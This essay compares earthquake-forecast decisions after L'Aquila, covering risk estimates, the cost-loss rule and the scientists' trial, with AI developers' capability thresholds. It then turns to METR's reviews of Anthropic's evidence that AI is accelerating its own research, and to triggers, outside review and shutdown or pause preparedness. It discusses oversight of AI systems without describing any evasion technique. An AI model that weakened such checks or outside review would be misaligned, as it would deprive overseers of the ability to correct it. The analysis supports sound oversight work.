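Gulia and colleagues give the long-term average as 0.002% a day, but this seems to be a slip, because they also say that such an earthquake occurs about once in 1,200 years, which works out at 0.0002% a day.

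By the standard methods, the danger had risen 20- to 45-fold but was still at most about 1 in 10,000 a day. Jordan estimates that the swarm had raised the probability perhaps as much as 100-fold, and that an alarm would still almost certainly have been false.

The much higher figure of 0.45% depends on the mix of sizes among the small earthquakes. Earthquakes normally become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, but in the last week before the L'Aquila earthquake they became only about 4.6 times rarer. Over the five units from magnitude 1.3, the smallest counted, to magnitude 6.3, this difference makes a large earthquake 50 times as likely for the same number of small ones.

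This is a long extrapolation, because the strongest earthquake in the swarm produced only about a hundredth of the ground motion needed to count as large. Gulia and colleagues also made the estimate years after the event. They say the method still needs to be tested on many other past swarms, including some that no large earthquake followed, and then on future ones. Until then, the mix of small earthquakes is an unvalidated precursor, as radon is, though a more plausible one.

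### Which precautions were worthwhile

Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) applied the cost-loss rule to L'Aquila by combining the probability of an earthquake with the number of deaths it would cause. According to Gulia and colleagues, the risk in that analysis was too low to justify evacuating even the most vulnerable buildings. Gulia and colleagues repeated the analysis, valuing a life at $1 million and assuming that evacuation costs $20, $50 or $500 per person per day.

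Suppose that someone in a weak stone house would have a 5% chance of dying in the earthquake. If the chance of the earthquake is 0.01% a day, the chance of dying is 1 in 200,000 a day. At $1 million per life, the expected loss is $5 a day, so only precautions that cost less than that are worthwhile:

| Precaution | Cost per person per day | Worthwhile if the daily chance exceeds | At 0.01% | At 0.45% |
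|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive evacuation | $500 | 1% | no | no |
| Moderately priced evacuation | $50 | 0.1% | no | yes |
| Cheap evacuation | $20 | 0.04% | no | yes |
| A night in the car or with relatives in a safer house | $3 | 0.006% | yes | yes |

The 5% and the $3 are invented, but the results for evacuation agree with both studies. Gulia and colleagues used their 0.45% estimate and found that the risk passed the $50 threshold three days before the earthquake.

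The answer depends heavily on the value placed on a life and on the building. At $10 million per life, the expected loss at 0.01% would be $50 a day, enough to justify the cheap evacuation. In a modern building where the chance of dying was 0.1%, it would be $1 a day even at that value. The same advice for the whole city would therefore have been too cautious for some residents or not cautious enough for others.

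The authorities had good reason not to evacuate L'Aquila. If they evacuated a city whenever the daily chance of a large earthquake reached 0.01%, they would evacuate it on about 10,000 days for each one that occurred. But a family in an old house could reasonably have slept elsewhere after a strong tremor, as many people in the region already did. This cost the state nothing, but the reassurances discouraged people from doing it.

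Herrmann, Zechar and Wiemer (2016), in *Communicating Time-Varying Seismic Risk during an Earthquake Sequence*, applied the same approach to a magnitude 6.6 earthquake striking a city. They found that evacuating parts of the centre would be justified if an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more came first. No earthquake nearly that strong preceded the one at L'Aquila.

### What the trial was about

In 2010, prosecutors accused the defendants of a "generic and ineffective" assessment of the risk and of giving the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. Scientific societies around the world protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, but the defendants were not charged with failing to predict one. The judgment of the Tribunale di L'Aquila lists the offences as negligent homicide and negligent injury. The case concerned 29 of the 309 deaths, according to the magazine Eos.

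On 22 October 2012 the court convicted all seven defendants and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had requested. Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* reports that the judge, Marco Billi, blamed them for taking part uncritically in Bertolaso's "media operation".

The case against the advice was serious. The Major Risks Commission existed to assess danger, and its members knew that local people were frightened and wanted guidance. According to Physics World, they reportedly concluded that the swarm did not increase the risk of a major earthquake. If so, they were wrong, not merely incomplete. Vittorini and other relatives testified that official reassurances had kept their families indoors.

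In their defence, the scientists could point out that their published conclusion was correct and that De Bernardinis had given the interview before they met. It was also hard to prove what had caused the deaths. Science in the net's *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake* objects that the prosecution never made clear whether it blamed the meeting, the press conference or the interview, and that the conviction rested on collective responsibility. To assess causation, the trial court used a theory from social science about how groups form shared beliefs, while the appeal court relied on general rules of experience (Crispi, 2018, *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*).

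On 10 November 2014 the appeal court acquitted the six scientists and engineers and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's Supreme Court upheld the six acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a statement from INGV, the national geophysics institute where two of the six had worked. Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports that the court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction. His sentence was suspended, according to the news site Blitz Quotidiano. Bertolaso stood trial separately and was acquitted in 2016.

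Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey thought the appeal court's outcome was appropriate, but warned seismologists not to treat it as a vindication. She thinks a technically correct forecast is not a good one if people can't use it properly, and that scientists share responsibility for how others communicate it. The Geological Society's *L'Aquila Verdict* calls the communication "lamentable" but blames the civil protection system.

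The final verdicts sensibly distinguish an incomplete statement from a false one. They assign responsibility less well, because De Bernardinis was repeating a message that Bertolaso had described before the meeting.

### What the Jordan commission recommended

Weeks after the earthquake, Bertolaso appointed ten scientists from nine countries, led by the American seismologist Thomas Jordan, to advise the Italian government on how to use earthquake forecasts. They announced their findings in October 2009 and completed their full report in 2011.

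Jordan and colleagues recommended that Italy publish earthquake probabilities continuously, including in quiet periods. People would then know what a normal figure looks like before a crisis, and there would be less of a gap in official information for amateur predictions to fill. Forecasting methods would have to pass tests on past earthquakes, and their forecasts of future earthquakes would be continually compared with those of simpler models. They also recommended that the government decide in advance which precautions to take at which probabilities.

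They wanted an independent panel of experts to interpret the forecasts. Jordan later explained that scientific advisers should estimate the hazard, while civil authorities should weigh the downsides of acting and of doing nothing. In L'Aquila, officials who wanted to calm the public had decided on the scientific conclusion before the scientists met.

California had handled an earthquake swarm better only weeks earlier. On 24 March 2009, a magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck near the southern end of the San Andreas fault during the swarm. A council of experts conferred by telephone within four hours and told the state's emergency agency that the chance of a major earthquake over the next several days had risen to between 1% and 5%. The normal chance was about 0.003% a day. No major earthquake followed, which was consistent with a forecast of at most 5%.

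The Californian system had its own problems. The advice took a full day to reach the agency's local offices, and the state issued no formal public advisory, although it had issued one for a weaker earthquake nearby in 2001. The system also wouldn't have produced an alert for L'Aquila, because its lowest alert level for major earthquakes starts at a probability of 0.1% over three days, and the standard estimates for L'Aquila imply at most about 0.03%.

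### Publishing very low probabilities

Italy had no procedure for short-term forecasts before the earthquake. The day after the earthquake, the national geophysics institute began producing 24-hour aftershock forecasts as a scientific test, and these forecasts later proved skilful. By 2014 Italian scientists had described the country's first official system for forecasting earthquakes in general.

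Other countries had started forecasting earlier, mainly for aftershocks, which are much more likely than a large earthquake with no recent one before it. Japan has issued aftershock probabilities since 1998. In 2005 the US Geological Survey began publishing hourly maps of the chance of strong shaking in California. But Jordan and colleagues surveyed six countries and found that none had a regularly updated national forecasting system.

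Critics doubt that such low probabilities help anyone. Wang and Rogers argued in 2014 that preparedness should not fluctuate from day to day or week to week. Strong buildings protect people whether or not anyone forecasts the earthquake, and a forecast of 0.01% could distract from strengthening them or falsely reassure people. Jordan and colleagues agreed that building codes and strengthening old buildings do the most good, and admitted that nobody had convincingly shown how much short-term forecasts add.

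Jordan, Marzocchi and colleagues replied in *Operational earthquake forecasting can enhance earthquake preparedness* (2014) that people and organisations make decisions about earthquakes all the time and need short-term forecasts alongside long-term ones. A forecast might prompt a hospital to check its generator or a family to move a heavy bookcase away from a bed. Azarbakht and Douglas suggested in *Decision support system for community earthquake drills* (2022) that forecasts be used to decide when to hold drills, which are useful practice even if no earthquake follows.

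"Forty-five times as likely as usual" and "a 99.99% chance of no large earthquake today" were both true descriptions of the risk in L'Aquila. An agency that publishes only one of them will frighten people or reassure them too much, so it should give both, along with the precautions that make sense at that level of risk.

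## Anthropic's capability thresholds and METR's 2026 investigation

After the L'Aquila earthquake, Jordan's commission advised Italy to decide in advance which precautions to take at which probabilities. Some AI developers also commit to precautions in advance, but tie them to what a model can do. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

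Developers cannot safely test whether a model would help someone build such a weapon, so they test models on related tasks, such as solving problems in laboratory work, and treat high scores as precursors of the danger. These precursors are unvalidated because developers have no series of real attacks to check them against.

### The precaution of May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. They included filters to block help with these weapons and tighter security to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold. It applied the protections because it could not rule this out, as it had been able to do for earlier models.

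Suppose 5% of new models can give seriously dangerous help, and a set of tests flags 95% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. An unflagged model then has a 0.3% chance of being dangerous, and a flagged model has a 33% chance. A developer that protects every flagged model will do so unnecessarily two times in three. Protecting them all is still reasonable if an attack would do far more harm than the protections cost.

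The tests become less informative when harmless models also get high scores. If the tests come to flag 90% of harmless models, a flagged model has a 5.3% chance of being dangerous, barely more than before testing. Developers call such tests saturated. A developer that still protects every model it can't clear will end up protecting nearly every model, without being able to tell which ones need it.

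Even when the protections turn out to be unnecessary, filters block some legitimate researchers and security slows down the developer's own staff. The protections can also fail. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological filtering that it had not noticed earlier.

The "cannot rule it out" rule is much more burdensome when the dangerous ability is accelerating AI research. A developer can filter questions about nerve agents and still sell its model, but it uses the model to speed up its own research every day, so caution would mean slowing that work.

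### The survey of 16 staff

AI that speeds up AI research could help build better AI, which would speed up research further. Dangerous new abilities might then appear suddenly, before anyone had prepared for them. This forecast of a capability jump has a stated cause, and in 2026 Anthropic and METR tried to find out whether the first step, AI speeding up AI research, had begun.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five of the 16 at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that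 no participant believed the model met the threshold.

In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this argument's conclusion. The survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 0.1% and someone who thought it was 45% would both have ticked it. Under the cost-loss rule, those two estimates could justify completely different precautions, and a reader can't tell from the answer whether the person's estimate was "very low". METR suggested adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people write any percentage.

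Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct answers that overstated the risk but not ones that understated it. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, although it received only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

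Staff read in the survey's opening line that their answers would help to rule the next safety level in or out, and a table heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could have nudged them towards lower answers. It also doubted that staff can judge how much AI helps them. In a controlled trial in early 2025, METR had found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR (2026) thinks programmers probably get more help from newer tools, but its later trial gave only very weak evidence of how much. Lower pay had changed who took part, and METR couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

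METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had asked about the wrong event. Research could move much faster without AI replacing researchers completely, for example if AI did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it removed nothing from it.

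### How METR measured the speed-up

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's test scores for unreleased models, records of computing and efficiency, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key people. Beforehand, they thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to get harder as it advances and depends on growing amounts of computing power.

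METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that most of the project's staff thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They also thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

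The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Among Anthropic's public models, Mythos Preview had looked like an outlier followed by little growth, but it no longer did once unreleased models were included. Anthropic had reported a ratio of 1.7 in the technical report for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

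METR then looked for causes of the acceleration. It was confident that computing power for training had not grown faster than before, which ruled out the most obvious explanation other than AI. According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The staff's own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, people using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Even if the figure were right, it would not mean that the company progressed 12 times as fast. If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster but doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for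 experiments to finish, the whole job takes 54% of the original time, so it goes only 1.8 times as fast.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had raised a similar doubt in April about an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, calling it very unlikely that AI was as valuable as having every employee do everything four times faster.

METR's ratio also depends on the comparison period. Suppose the index rose by 14 points a year before October 2025 and by 26.6 afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If 14 was unusually low and the normal rate was 18, the ratio would be about 1.5. METR acknowledges that the early rate may have been unusually low, and that the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check. Naam's figures from inside AI companies are another reason not to assume that all work has sped up equally, because they show AI struggling with much shorter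 tasks than METR's horizons imply. But METR could also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated gains in real use.

The finding surprised many forecasters. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. As late as September, the technical report for Claude Opus 5.5 gave only a lower bound of 1.5 for the speed-up.

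### Google DeepMind's contrary finding

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to the news site Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

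The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic may use AI more effectively and each company measures progress on its own index. AI could also be helping even if the rate of progress is steady. If research is getting harder, a company might need more and more help from AI to keep up its old pace. That could explain why Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind, in an interview that The News International reported in late November, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

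The same distinction affects METR's result. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its pace in 2024 and 2025, but Anthropic's August risk report compared it with the pace Anthropic would have had without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without the extra help from AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would be making Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2), or somewhat more, because it was already helping a little before October 2025. Anthropic could therefore cross a threshold of two by METR's definition but not by the risk report's.

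### What readers could not check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed material, which they did. METR had submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks and a detailed description of the data METR had seen.

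The removal of evidence from the public version matters most for METR's forecast. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in ideas, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Without the removed evidence, readers can't tell which facts changed METR's mind or whether they would have drawn the same conclusion. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

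Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risk METR was investigating. That danger is real, but the public needn't depend on a single group of reviewers. A second team could examine the same private evidence without seeing METR's conclusions first. If the two teams disagreed widely, readers would learn how much the conclusions depend on judgement. Anthropic could also publish cryptographic hashes of the removed passages, as it did for unpublished software flaws, so that it could later prove what METR had seen.

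METR is more independent than Anthropic's own staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. But Anthropic controlled both METR's access and the final text. Zvi supports going further and having Congress subpoena the full report.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

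Anthropic acknowledged in its public August risk report that its researchers were working much faster with AI's help, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

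The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell how close that estimate was to two or how uncertain Anthropic was. If the central estimate were 1.9, with a 90% range from 1.3 to 2.8, the chance that the true figure exceeds two would be about 40%. American intelligence analysts would call that "unlikely", but "not yet" makes it sound close to zero. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

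Anthropic could have published its estimate of the speed-up, the range around it and the chance that the true figure exceeded two, without revealing how it had achieved the speed-up. The company itself made the estimate, judged it against its own threshold and chose the public wording. Jordan's commission had wanted to keep scientific advice separate from such decisions.

METR's result also lost precision as others repeated it. Zvi summarised the range of 1.3 to 3 as a confidence interval, but METR had attached no probability to it. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty about the index's growth, not about whether the index measures the right thing. A government official who reads only that Anthropic's AI is improving "twice as fast" won't learn that most of the evidence concerns well-specified tasks.

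People still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a comment quoted by Zvi that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

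A model can cross an early warning threshold while the risk of catastrophe is low, because a warning is meant to leave time to act, but crossing the threshold should have a consequence. In February, Anthropic had written that if it became less confident that its models could not automate research, it would need to make its risk reports more comprehensive. That would help outsiders follow the argument, but it would not protect anyone unless it led to further action.

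### Triggers that outsiders can observe

Developers can avoid arguments about words such as "dramatic" by tying each response to a measurement. In its May review, METR recommended tracking spending on the inputs to AI research and algorithmic efficiency, which is how much computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. A developer could commit in advance to stronger security or an outside review if such an indicator passed a stated value.

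The value needs to be lower than the level that would be dangerous. Suppose a developer wants to respond when progress reaches twice its old rate, and that its measurement has a typical error of about 16%, roughly what METR's interval for the index implies. The table gives the chance that a single measurement would set off the trigger:

| True rate of progress, compared with before | Trigger at a measured 1.5 | Trigger at a measured 2 |
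|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0.6% | almost none |
| 1.3 | 19% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 4% |
| 2 | 96% | 50% |
| 3 | almost certain | 99% |

A trigger at two would miss half of the cases in which progress had exactly doubled. A trigger at 1.5 would catch nearly all of them and would rarely go off if nothing had changed. However, METR made its measurement about a year after the acceleration began. An earlier measurement would have used fewer models and had a larger error.

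A poor indicator could make such a trigger useless. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain. A trigger based on lines of code would have gone off long before research had doubled in speed. Developers could also change an indicator without changing the risk, for example by releasing fewer models or moving work to projects the indicator doesn't cover.

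Triggers are still better than waiting for the evidence before making every decision, because the developer must choose the measurement before knowing whether the result will be inconvenient. They work only if someone outside the company can see the data. An unreleased model can't set off a trigger based on public scores, and METR raised its estimate because of the unreleased models.

### Preparing without a reliable probability

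A developer can also prepare its response without first agreeing on how likely the danger is. If stronger security takes nine months to build, models improving at 1.3 times the old pace would advance in that time by as much as they used to in about 12 months. At twice the old pace, they would make 18 months' worth of progress, and at three times, 27. A developer that can't tell which pace is right can start early enough for the fastest, or find ways to build the security in less time.

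This approach suits measures that are useful in many situations, such as protecting models from theft, making sure people can still do essential work without AI, and practising how to shut a system down. Anthropic withdrew two public models in June 2026 after the US government restricted them, so it can withdraw a public model when it has to. Withdrawing an internal model that its researchers depend on would be harder, and a developer could find out how much harder by withdrawing one for a day.

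Deciding what to prepare for still requires probabilities, because nobody can afford to prepare for everything. But the cost-loss rule can be used to find how likely a loss must be before a measure is worth buying. If a measure costs $20 million and would prevent a loss of $10 billion, it is worth buying whenever the chance of that loss is above 0.2%. People who put the chance at 1% and at 25% can therefore agree to buy it without resolving their disagreement. They would still disagree about spending $1 billion to prevent the same loss, since the break-even point would be 10%.

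Pausing development is expensive. In September, while METR was still investigating, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Amodei and the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence are among the supporters of a joint statement, reprinted by Clark, that automated AI research may be close and that its effect on progress is hard to predict. The supporters argue that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

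Governments and companies give up less by preparing an option to slow down than by slowing down, because they can agree on the rules and how to check compliance before deciding whether to use them. The option is only valuable if they can use it quickly. If they spend a year negotiating after a trigger is met, a company progressing at twice its old rate will make as much progress as it used to make in two years before anyone slows down.
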